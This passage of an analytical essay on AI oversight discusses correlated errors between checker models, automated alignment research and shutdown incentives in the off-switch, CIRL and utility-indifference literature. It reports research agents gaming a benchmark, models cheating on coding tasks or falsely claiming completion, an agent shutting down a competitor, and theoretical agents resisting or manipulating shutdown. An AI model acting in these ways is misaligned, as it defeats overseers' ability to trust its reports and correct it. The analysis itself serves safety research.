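The direction of these effects is more believable than the percentages. Engels and colleagues calculated the success rates from the fitted lines instead of running the chains of oversight. They told the Houdinis to deceive, and in Wargames another model decided who had won. The alarming result for Backdoor Code also has a milder explanation, since more capable Houdinis more often wrote a hidden fault that worked, but their working faults were no more likely to get past the Guard.

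### Checkers that make the same mistakes

An overseer catches only the mistakes it wouldn't make itself, so two equally accurate overseers may differ greatly in usefulness. A rating that reduces an overseer's skill to a single number doesn't capture this difference.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how far two models' mistakes overlap. The measure they build on can be written as

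$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where *c*_obs is the share of questions on which the models are both right or both wrong, and *c*_exp is the share one would expect by chance. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will agree in this sense on 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is 0.5. The researchers' own version also uses the models' stated probabilities and treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

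Under the simple version, if an agent and its checker each make mistakes in a fraction *e* of cases, the checker will miss a fraction *e* + κ(1 − *e*) of the agent's mistakes. The table gives this fraction for two invented pairs.

| | Weaker pair | Stronger pair |
|---|---|---|
| Cases each model gets wrong | 20% | 10% |
| Overlap in mistakes (κ) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Agent's mistakes that the checker misses | 36% | 55% |
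| All cases that are wrong and unnoticed | 7.2% | 5.5% |

The company is better off with the stronger pair because fewer bad entries get into its books, but the checker misses a larger share of the mistakes that remain. That share approaches κ as the models approach perfect accuracy. Oversight by similar models can therefore become less effective even while the overall results improve.

The evidence suggests that models' mistakes overlap more as capability grows. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. They found that models in the more capable groups made more similar mistakes. A company that buys its agent from one developer and its checker from another may therefore get less independence than it expects.

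Models also tend to favour similar models when acting as judges. Nine judges marked free-text answers from other models without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%. The preference persisted after controlling for accuracy. It was generally stronger in small judges, though, and the verdicts of more capable judges followed real accuracy more closely.

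A strong model also seems to learn less from a weak one when the two are similar. In 12 pairs of models tested on 15 tasks, the strong model improved more where its mistakes differed more from the weak model's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy. These results are correlations, mostly from multiple-choice questions and from models that are now old, so they don't show how often today's models would miss each other's mistakes in a long piece of work.

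The same experiment shows how much the PGR depends on the choice of ceiling. On average, the weak supervisors were 79.2% accurate, and the strong models trained on their labels were 82.5% accurate. Strong models trained on correct answers reached 86.3%, and with that as the ceiling, the PGR is about 0.46. But the weak models correctly answered some questions that the strong models got wrong even after this training. If the ceiling includes those answers, it rises to 89.2%, and the PGR for the same models falls to 0.33.

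### Leike's substitute for aligning superintelligence

If people can't keep up with the models they oversee, perhaps AI can do the research needed to close the gap. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team and co-authored the 2023 weak-to-strong experiments, argued for this in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026. He concedes that aligning a superintelligence might be extremely difficult, but argues that people don't have to do it directly. In his view, they only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research, and that they trust more than themselves to do it well.

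This replaces the problem of aligning a superintelligence with that of aligning a system roughly as capable as people, so the difficulty is conditional on a lower level of capability. Leike's optimism therefore doesn't contradict the view that aligning a superintelligence is far beyond anyone's present ability, since the two claims concern different tasks.

Leike gives two reasons for thinking the new task is easier. The first is that people will be able to understand what a human-level researcher does, because alignment research is their own field. The second is that if people could work out how to align a superintelligence, such a researcher could too. But it is very uncertain whether people could, and this second reason is about finding a solution, whereas the overseers' job is to recognise one.

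The evidence that such a researcher can be trusted comes mainly from automated audits, in which one model tries to provoke bad behaviour in another and a third judges the result. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. Anthropic also nearly eliminated misbehaviour by models acting as agents with fairly simple changes to training. When staff removed some training data that had made Opus 4.5 more aware of being tested, its behaviour improved, which is evidence against the worry that it behaved well only because it knew it was being tested.

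By then, Claude was writing almost all of the team's research code and reading most of its transcripts. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools.

All this happened on what Leike calls "easy mode", because people can still understand what the models write. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports similar reservations from two other researchers. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic says the crucial test will be overseeing systems smarter than people, which nobody has yet had to do. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, says simple methods of scalable oversight have worked better than he expected, but he thinks much will break down once models far exceed human ability.

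Leike also admits that Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on hard "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear test of success, even though its oversight research focused on them for much of the year. The team doesn't really know why. Its best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which it has labels don't benefit from reasoning, so methods that rely on reasoning don't help.

This matters because alignment research is a hard fuzzy task. Leike thinks people can work around the difficulty by turning parts of the research into scores, such as the PGR, and by having models that lack a feel for promising ideas try many ideas and replicate the interesting results. He adds that researchers spend only a small part of their time deciding which ideas are worth pursuing. But the time a decision takes is a poor measure of its importance. The company's owners might spend one afternoon a year deciding what the accounts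 should show, and all the bookkeeping depends on that decision.

A reader's comment on the post raises a better objection. Science can be trustworthy even when individual scientists have poor judgment, because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise each other's work. If one model, or a few similar ones, does most of the research, the field loses this protection. People can't simply check the fuzzy parts, because the work involves small judgments throughout, such as which pattern in the data is worth reporting. Replication won't help much if the models doing it make the same mistake.

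### What automated researchers have done so far

Later in 2026, Wen, Qiu, Leike and colleagues tested the idea on weak-to-strong training itself in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They gave nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 a small and a larger open model, and asked the agents to raise the PGR on a test of predicting which chat answers people prefer. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

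The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming tasks. But when the researchers tried another top method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the score improved by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect that they applied the method badly and that the agents' methods tend to exploit features of the particular models and data.

The agents also cheated. One trick was to change a single answer, resubmit the whole set and see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. On the programming tasks, agents ran the code they were supposed to be judging, so they needed neither the weak supervisor nor the strong model. The researchers had not foreseen these tricks, and after they blocked some, the agents found others. The PGR does make alignment research gradable, as Leike had said, but a high score is weaker evidence on its own when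 the agent doing the research is more capable. People could still find the cheating here because they had the correct answers and could read the agents' methods.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner took more precautions in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. In August 2026 they reported that agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 had reduced ten kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents never saw the test questions, and on all ten failures the best method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents didn't know about. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Methods the agents had tuned on only one benchmark did not generalize, so the variety of measures evidently mattered.

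The best methods also beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures for which people had made proposals. Chen and colleagues rightly don't treat this as a fair contest, since the researchers could not revise their ideas and each winning method was the best of about 150. More importantly for Leike's plan, they deliberately left out tasks that people find hard to grade. The study shows that AI can do a good deal of alignment research when a benchmark measures whether the work has succeeded. The monitor that checked the agents' code for cheating was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have had the same blind spots as the agents.

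### Research that is wrong and convincing

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026), argues that using AI to automate alignment research could end in disaster even if the AI is honest and isn't secretly pursuing a goal of its own.

In one plan for oversight, each model helps people study its successor and estimate the chance that the successor is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, developers deploy the successor, which then helps assess the next model. The research might fail to find a way to align the successor, but people would then at least know that they had failed. It would be worse if the research wrongly convinced people that the successor was safe.

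Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes in research done by AI to be harder to catch than mistakes in research done by people. Training an AI on people's approval removes only the errors that people notice. Some errors will also be kinds that no reviewer looks for. For example, an AI doing research might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. AI can also produce research much faster than people can read it.

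Individually sound studies can also add up to a false conclusion. If ten studies each have a 30% chance of clearing a model that is in fact scheming, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten clear it is about six in a million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being wrong in a way that leads every study to clear the model, the chance of a unanimous mistake is at least 10%. An assessor who overlooks the shared assumption would underestimate this chance by a factor of more than 10,000, even if each study reported its own uncertainty correctly.

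These are arguments about what could happen, and nobody has yet measured how often such mistakes get past reviewers. Human researchers share assumptions too. But current models give some grounds for concern. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible programming tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished the task in 29% of cases. People can usually catch such errors today. In most fields, they could also correct the errors they missed later, but deploying a dangerous model may not leave time for that.

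The two obvious remedies bring back the problems described above. Developers could train models on research tasks that people can grade and hope the skill carries over to tasks that people can't grade, but checking whether it has would require grading those tasks. Or they could break a hard judgment into easier parts, but some of the parts will still require judgment, and someone will have to combine the answers while allowing for their shared errors.

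### Whether the plan is circular

Using AI to do alignment research can seem circular, because people need the research to know which AI they can trust, and they need a trustworthy AI to do the research. Soares and Fallenstein warn against asking a deceptive AI to remedy its own deception, which is circular in the same way.

In a talk at Anthropic in April 2025, published as *video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Carlsmith called safe automation of alignment research basically the key question for solving alignment. In the essay behind the talk, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he concludes that people have a real chance of succeeding but could fail in many ways. The main obstacles he lists include the difficulty of evaluating the research and the danger that the AIs doing it are scheming. He recommends automating experimental work first and using it to help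 with the rest.

If the first model is weak enough for people to check unaided, it can help them check a slightly stronger one, and so on. This is a good reason to reject the charge of circularity, at least at the start. Oversight becomes circular only if, at some stage, nobody can judge the research except the model whose trustworthiness is in question. Whether that happens is an empirical question that depends on how quickly the models improve and how quickly people learn to grade fuzzy work.

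The speed at which models improve could be the harder part of oversight. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that capability research may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research. Developers can judge capability by objective measures such as revenue, and they can try again after a failure, but judging alignment ultimately depends on fallible people. If that is right, automation will tend to widen the gap between capability and oversight, even if it also makes overseers more productive.

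### A low risk that came from limited ability

A finding that AI risk is low does not necessarily show that oversight is keeping pace with the models' capability. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report on Mythos 5 and a model it had not released. The report raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, partly because Mythos 5 had shut down a competing agent in an experiment.

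METR published its review of the report's section on misalignment in October. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary, METR questioned Anthropic's methods but agreed that the risk was low. It agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR considered the report far from adequate to rule out misalignment with confidence and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

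To see why neither control nor alignment can take the credit, it helps to divide the risk into factors:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(\text{able}) \times P(\text{tries, if able}) \times P(\text{nobody stops it, if able and trying})$$

Alignment should reduce the chance that a model tries to cause a catastrophe, and control should reduce the chance that it succeeds. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, a 50% chance of trying if it is able, and a 40% chance of succeeding if it tries. The risk is only 0.2%, even though the model's goals and the company's safeguards are both terrible. If its successor has a 50% chance of being able and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 10%. In practice, the chance of success may rise too, because a more capable model is likely to be better at evading its monitors.

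Anthropic's alignment training or monitoring might be quite good, and METR's verdict doesn't show that either is as bad as this. But when the first factor is tiny, a low total is almost no evidence about the other two. If a bookkeeping agent can't work out how to make a bank transfer, the fact that it has never stolen anything is no evidence that it is honest or that the payment limits work. Someone who ranks control as the easier problem because risk reports keep coming out low is therefore mistaking the models' weakness for good control.

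METR had found a similar weakness in Anthropic's reasoning before. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported the claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development.

A judgment that risk is low because a model's abilities are limited also holds only while they stay limited. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR has since estimated that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's own work on AI research. If limited ability would have kept the risk low for two more years at the old pace, it would do so for about one year at the new pace.

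## How goal specification and control change each other

A system that is too weak to disable its off switch is easy to stop. Whether a more capable system would disable the switch depends on its goals and on what it believes about them, so control is partly a problem of goal specification. Control also makes goal specification easier, because the goal can be less exact when people can stop and correct the system.

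### A robot that can wait for permission

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot whose goal is to do what is best for a person, but which isn't sure what that is. The robot can take a given action immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

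Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the person never makes a mistake, waiting for the person to decide is worth 6, because the person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. The robot therefore leaves its off switch alone, since the person's decision gives it information it lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that, with a person who always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the other options and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be good or bad.

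People do make mistakes, however. If the person gives the wrong answer in a fraction *e* of cases, waiting is worth

$$0.6 \times 10 \times (1-e) \;-\; 0.4 \times 10 \times e \;=\; 6 - 10e$$

and the robot prefers to act once *e* exceeds 0.4. Now suppose the robot wrongly puts a probability of 0.99 on +10. It values acting at 9.8 and waiting at 9.9 − 10*e*, so an error rate above 1% is enough to make it bypass the person. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot defers only as long as it thinks the person is less likely to be wrong than it is.

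Suppose the person is wrong 5% of the time and the true odds are 60 to 40. A robot with accurate beliefs waits, and the person gets 5.5 on average. The overconfident robot acts, and the person gets 2 on average, although the off switch and the person are the same in both cases. The developers could correct the robot's beliefs or find an overseer who is wrong less than 1% of the time. How good the overseer has to be therefore depends on how well the developers specified the goal.

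The robot's decision to wait also depends on how bad it believes a mistake would be. If it believes acting has a 99% chance of gaining 10 and a 1% chance of losing 500, acting is worth 4.9 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 14.9*e*, where *e* is the person's error rate. It will wait unless *e* is more than about 34%.

A flat error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make more mistakes when less is at stake, so that the chance of a person allowing an action worth *U* is

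$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-U/\beta)}$$

where β is larger for less rational people. Someone who is wrong 5% of the time about an action worth +10 or −10 would be wrong 43% of the time about one worth +1 or −1. With its original 60–40 beliefs, the robot would wait for this person's answer on the large decision and go ahead on the small one, which is roughly what an employer would want. For some people it shouldn't wait at all. A car driving a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

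If the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

Here π′ is how quickly the chance of permission rises as the action gets better, and Pr(*C*) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty (σ²) favours waiting, provided the person's answers track what is good for them. A strong opinion on the robot's part (a large |μ|) counts against waiting. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumptions about the bell curve and the form of human error as unrealistic, and finds that the robot's choice still depends on only five statistics.

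Developers can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible. A robot that is less certain than its evidence warrants is easier to correct but less useful, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that its usefulness falls more steeply when it has more actions to choose from.

Waiting may also have a downside, such as interrupting the person. With 60–40 odds and a perfect overseer, the robot would accept a loss of up to 4 to wait. At 99% confidence, it would accept a loss of only 0.1. Mythos 5's training penalized unnecessary clarifying questions, which amounted to increasing the loss from waiting. The comparison is loose because a language model doesn't necessarily weigh expected values, but it suggests how a modest penalty on questions could matter most in a model that is already overconfident.

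### Mistakes that uncertainty doesn't cover

The robot in the off-switch game has the right list of possible rewards, even when it gives them the wrong probabilities. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers what happens if the programmers get the list itself wrong. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a person knows the reward and a robot tries to earn it for them while learning what it is.

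In Carey's example, the robot can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the person knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programmer has got a sign wrong and the robot calculates 2 + 52θ instead, which gives 2 or 54. The robot is still uncertain about θ, but both values are more than 1, so it takes the risky option whatever the person says. The person therefore gets −50 in 5% of cases, which contributes −2.5 to their expected payoff. The other outcomes are worth at most 2, so the expected payoff is negative whatever orders the person gives.

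Adding an off switch changes nothing, because the faulty robot has no reason to obey it. Carey then supposes the programmers hard-code the robot to shut down when told to. A person who orders the safe option, and orders a shutdown if the robot disobeys, gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can find a way to avoid the state in which the switch works, it will do so, and the average is negative again.

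These games prove that one wrong sign can undo the guarantee in the off-switch game. They don't show how often this would happen, because the payoffs and the 10% chance of a fault are invented. Carey recommends a shutdown module that is small and simple enough for people to verify and that works even when the rest of the system is badly wrong. The system would also need a small incentive to keep the module and no incentive to remove it. Carey thinks this is quite feasible. If so, control would depend on a few lines of code being right, and much less on the goal.

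*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines a more ordinary mistake, in which the robot's description of the goal leaves something out. A person gives the robot a series of orders, and the robot infers from them what the person cares about. Milli and colleagues prove that if the person sometimes gives bad orders, a robot that acts on its best estimate of their preferences does better than one that always obeys, but only by sometimes disobeying. The proof assumes that the robot's model of the person is correct.

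In their simulations, the person cared about ten features of each action. Robots that were missing some of these features disobeyed too often, and could do worse than if they had always followed orders. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than they needed to be, but eventually did as well as possible. If the bookkeeping agent's model of the owners includes cost and punctuality but not loyalty to old suppliers, it will treat an order to pay an old supplier early as a mistake and may ignore it.

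Milli and colleagues suggest a trial period, during which the robot obeys every order and checks whether its model can explain the orders. If it can't, the robot goes on obeying. A trial of ten orders improved the results when the model was missing features and did no harm when none were missing. Carey points out that the trial can miss a flaw in the model. If the model treats two different actions as the same, it will predict the person's orders perfectly, and the robot may then carry out the worse action every time. If the better action is shutting down, the robot could forever ignore orders to shut down.

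A person may be unable to convey their goal fully to a robot through actions alone, even if neither makes mistakes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) considers a robot that treats people's actions as evidence of their goals. If every action that is best for the true goal is also best for some other goal, seeing the person take such an action can't make the robot certain of the true goal, however rational the person is.

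For example, suppose that paying a supplier today is best under the owners' real goal, while paying today or tomorrow is equally good under a rival goal. The agent expects people to choose at random between equally good actions. If it initially assigns the real goal a 1% probability, seeing an owner pay today raises that to only about 2%. The paper's remedy is for people to choose actions that teach the agent their goal, and for the agent to interpret those actions as teaching. This is a reasonable way to improve control, but it requires the overseer to do more than press a button.

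### Deference that ends when the learning ends

The off-switch game assumes that the robot can learn about the goal only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself. The Arbital entry *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into an objection to relying on a robot's uncertainty about the goal to keep it under control.

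Suppose an AI sees its programmers reach for the off switch and infers that it has been pursuing the wrong goal. Two other goals seem equally likely to be right. A compromise between them would score 5 out of 10 by either standard. Shutting down would score 7, because people would then pursue the right goal themselves. But the AI could also avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which goal is right, and then score 10. Even if the studying lowers that score by 2, this plan is the best of the three. An AI that foresees this will resist being shut down while it is still uncertain.

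Preventing this by making the AI believe that it can't learn any more would conflict with its reason for deferring. It was willing to defer only because it thought that people's behaviour reflected the right goal, and if that is true, it can learn the goal by watching them.

The argument assumes an AI that can resist shutdown and can learn what it needs without people's cooperation. It is also a worry only if the AI would end up with the wrong goal after all its learning. According to Arbital, if developers knew how to ensure that the AI would learn the right goal, they could simply build it to learn that way and let it improve itself.

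Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post explaining the dispute, imagines an AI that tries to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI needs people only until it learns the colour. The post also reports an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper. Russell argued that giving an AI a way to find out human values is real progress, just as an algorithm for square roots is an advance on guessing the square root of one enormous number. Yudkowsky agreed, but objected that if the method arrives at the wrong values, the AI will pursue them and won't let anyone shut it down. Russell maintained that the AI would let itself be switched off, because it would start with weak assumptions about people's values and improve them gradually.

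Russell's case is strongest for an AI that still has a lot to learn from people and no easier way to learn it. Yudkowsky seems right about an AI that can finish learning without them, or can foresee doing so. Some defenders of Russell's approach reply that the fault then lies in the AI's initial assumptions about values, not in deference. They may be right, but then the failure of control is a failure of goal specification. Control through uncertainty can't be easier than specifying the goal for such an AI, because it works only if the goal is specified correctly.

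### Correctable systems need less exact goals

If control works even when the goal is wrong, the goal can be much less exact. Suppose each flaw in the bookkeeping agent's instructions costs $1,000 a day until someone fixes it, and the owners can accept an expected loss of $5,000 in the first year. If they can fix each flaw within a day, they can tolerate five. If nobody can change the agent for a year, a single flaw costs $365,000, so the chance of having one must be below about 1.4%. Writing instructions to that standard before anyone has used the agent is much harder than writing a decent draft.

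Confining a system to limited tasks also makes its goal easier to specify, because the goal only needs to be right about outcomes the system can or would try to bring about. If the system can do nothing except match payments to invoices, its owners needn't tell it how to treat a supplier in financial trouble. Arbital notes that an AI with somewhat wrong goals need not come into conflict with people if those goals concern only a task and leave it indifferent to everything else, or if it would lose more by fighting than it could gain from getting its way.

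Limits on what an agent can do make goal specification easier only while those limits hold. A bank can enforce a payment limit whatever the agent's goals are, provided the agent can't get around it. If the agent can, the limit works only if developers have trained or designed the agent to respect it.

### Why shutdown is hard to add to a goal

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes this disposition. A corrigible system tolerates or assists people's attempts to correct it, and doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them, and makes sure that people can also correct any systems it builds. An agent that maximises a fixed goal has reasons to do the opposite, because it will usually achieve less of that goal if someone turns it off or gives it a different one.

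Soares and colleagues argue that adding penalties for deception and tampering would give an agent a reason to search for ways of misleading people that fall outside the definition of deception. They think it would be a mistake to build a system that runs this search, even if the search failed.

They study a simplified version of the problem with one shutdown button. The agent acts, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent should pursue its normal goal unless they press the button, in which case it should shut down. It should do nothing to cause or prevent a press, and it should build only successors that also obey the button.

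The simplest design rewards the agent for its normal goal if nobody presses the button, and for shutting down if somebody does. It is hard to decide how large the second reward should be. In the invented figures below, normal operation is worth 100 and the chance of a press is 50%. The agent can give up 1 unit of normal performance to lower that chance to 10%, perhaps by deceiving the programmers, or to raise it to 90% by alarming them.

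| Reward for shutting down | Agent leaves the button alone | Agent makes a press less likely | Agent makes a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 89.1 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 99.1 | 99.9 |
| 200 | 150 | 109.1 | 189.9 |

The agent resists shutdown when the reward for shutting down is too low and tries to cause it when the reward is too high. If it can't reach the shutdown button itself, it might deliberately cause harm so that people press it. The agent leaves the button alone when the rewards for shutdown and normal operation are equal, but they won't stay equal by themselves. If the agent wins a lottery, for example, normal operation becomes more valuable and it has a reason to resist shutdown again.

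A technique called utility indifference, proposed by Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors, adjusts the reward to keep the two sides equal. Let *U*_N be the normal goal, *U*_S the goal of shutting down and *a* the agent's first action. After a press, the agent receives *U*_S plus a correction

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a]$$

Soares and colleagues prove that, with their version of this correction, the agent shuts down when someone presses the button and won't give up any normal performance to change the chance of a press. Before a press, the agent behaves exactly as if it believed nobody would press the button.

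As a result, an agent writing software for heavy machinery will make no effort to ensure that the machines also stop when someone presses the button. The agent can also gain by arranging for the button to be pressed when things go badly. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. If the agent builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the agent values this plan at 10.

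Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about counterfactuals might prevent the trick with the coin. They found the neglect of the machinery harder to fix, because it follows from the balancing itself. In 2019 another researcher constructed an agent that provably meets all their conditions for a shutdown button, though only under certain assumptions. All these results concern idealised agents that maximise a mathematical function. They show which incentives developers should look for, but a language model may not have those incentives in the same form.

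Even with a perfect shutdown button, someone would still have to specify what counts as shutting down. If an agent is halfway through constructing a building, stopping every machine at once might endanger people nearby, but taking down what it has built might require it to keep running for days. Still, defining shutdown involves specifying far less than everything people value, which is a good reason to try to solve control without first solving all of goal specification.

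### Designs that put control before goals

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) proposes making shutdown the agent's final goal. One advantage is that the goal acts as a tripwire, because an agent that becomes able to escape people's control will use that ability to shut itself down. Soares and colleagues had objected that the agent might manipulate people into shutting it down, but Goldstein argues that this problem is not so serious.

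An agent that can simply switch itself off is no use to a company, so its developers would have to keep the off switch out of reach until it had done some work. They would need to define when the work was finished, and the agent would look for the easiest way to meet that definition. Developers would therefore still have to specify the task correctly, but the design may limit the damage if they get it wrong, because the agent has no use for power or resources beyond what it needs to be switched off.

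Another recent design keeps deference and performance in separate scores and always gives deference priority. If disobeying a correction loses the agent 100 points and the best possible performance gains it 10, an error of 20 points in the scores still can't make disobedience worthwhile. Designers can therefore specify performance roughly, but they must specify deference precisely because the agent will follow whatever the deference score actually measures.

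Claude's constitution states a similar priority in ordinary language. The two versions of Mythos 5 suggest that developers can train a disposition that supports control to some degree. They also suggest that this disposition makes a model less useful, which gives developers a reason to train less of it, much as in the off-switch game.

### Whether alignment has to come before control

In *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, LaCroix (2022) claims that value alignment is "necessarily prior" to control. If this meant that developers must align a system before they can control it, designs that start with control would be a mistake.

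LaCroix's first reason is that control is a kind of alignment problem, because people value having control and a system they can't control isn't aligned with their values. The second is that even narrow AI systems can have the wrong objectives, whereas control becomes a problem only with much more powerful ones.

Even if both claims are true, they don't show which problem to solve first. One problem can arise in more cases than another without being harder or more urgent when both arise. For example, every driver has to choose a route, while only drivers in the mountains have to worry about overheating brakes, but a driver about to go down a mountain should still check the brakes before thinking about the route.

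The claim about narrow systems also depends on taking "control" to mean only control over a superintelligence. In the broader sense, a company can lack control over a weak agent, for example if nobody remembers who has the password. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that AI far below superintelligence can cause people to lose varying degrees of control. They define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. This requires the ability to set and change goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; enough capacity to deal with disturbances; and sufficient alignment between the goals of the system's parts.

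Chin and colleagues treat alignment as one part of control, while LaCroix treats control as one part of alignment. Both definitions are defensible, so defining one problem as part of the other doesn't settle which has to come first.

LaCroix also quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that if people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they want. His warning supports a different conclusion, that alignment is more urgent when people lack control. LaCroix accepts that alignment alone isn't enough either, because a system's values may change after developers have got them right.

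The best evidence against the priority claim comes from the economic theory that LaCroix uses. An employer and an employee may want different things, but if neither has private information, the employer can write a contract that makes the employee do exactly what the employer would have done. The employer gets control without changing the employee's goals. Similarly, a company that could see everything its bookkeeping agent did and reverse any of it wouldn't need the agent to share its values.

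The theory assumes that the employer can enforce the contract, but people may be unable to enforce one on a system far more capable than they are. Control over such a system would have to come from its willingness to accept correction, which developers would have to specify correctly and get the system to adopt. To that extent, LaCroix is right that some alignment has to come first, but developers could in principle achieve this kind of alignment before they know what else the system should value.

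## Checking the rankings that researchers have published

### Soares on aiming an AI and choosing its target

Soares holds that working out how to aim an AI at all is harder than working out where to aim it. He has in mind a system that can master fields such as physics and bioengineering well enough to threaten the whole world. In an online discussion in 2023, he wrote that "picking something worth optimizing for" makes up less than 20% of the problem, which implies that aiming is more than four times as hard as choosing the target. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett gives a more extreme split of 99% for aiming and 1% for choosing the target. This is part of what he calls a "very rough caricature" of the views of Soares, Yudkowsky and Bensinger, and he warns in a footnote that they might not endorse all of it.

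Soares explains in a footnote why he thinks the target is the easier part. He considers it hopeless to define goodness by hand and would specify it indirectly instead. Even that seems to him too difficult for the first such system, which people will probably deploy in a hurry. He would give that system a simple, limited goal that would be enough to end the period of acute danger, and leave the choice of a larger goal to a more reliable process later.

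Both shortcuts require that people can already make an AI pursue a chosen goal. An instruction to find out what people value and act on it is useful only if the AI will follow it, and a limited goal restrains an AI only if it pursues that goal and no other. A commenter on Hubinger's (2025) essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* made a similar point with numbers. Suppose people had a procedure that could work out what any system would want after ideal reflection, consulting outside sources as needed. Making Claude 3 Opus do what humanity would want on reflection would then take about 30 bits, enough to pick one item out of a billion. GPT-2, a far weaker model, would need 31. But nobody has the procedure or the bits, and nearly all the difficulty is in getting the procedure, since stating the target would be easy once people had it.

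Suppose aiming takes 80 units of work whenever people do it, and choosing a target takes 20 units if they can already aim and 200 if they can't. If they start with aiming, the total is 100 units and the target accounts for 20% of it. If they start with the target, the total is 280 units and the target accounts for about 71%. They should start with aiming, but the 20% depends on that order and isn't a fixed share of the difficulty. Now suppose aiming takes only 15 units. It should still come first, because the total is 35 units that way and 215 the other way. But aiming is now the easier problem, taking 15 units compared with 20 for the target, so needing one solution before another doesn't mean the first is harder to find.

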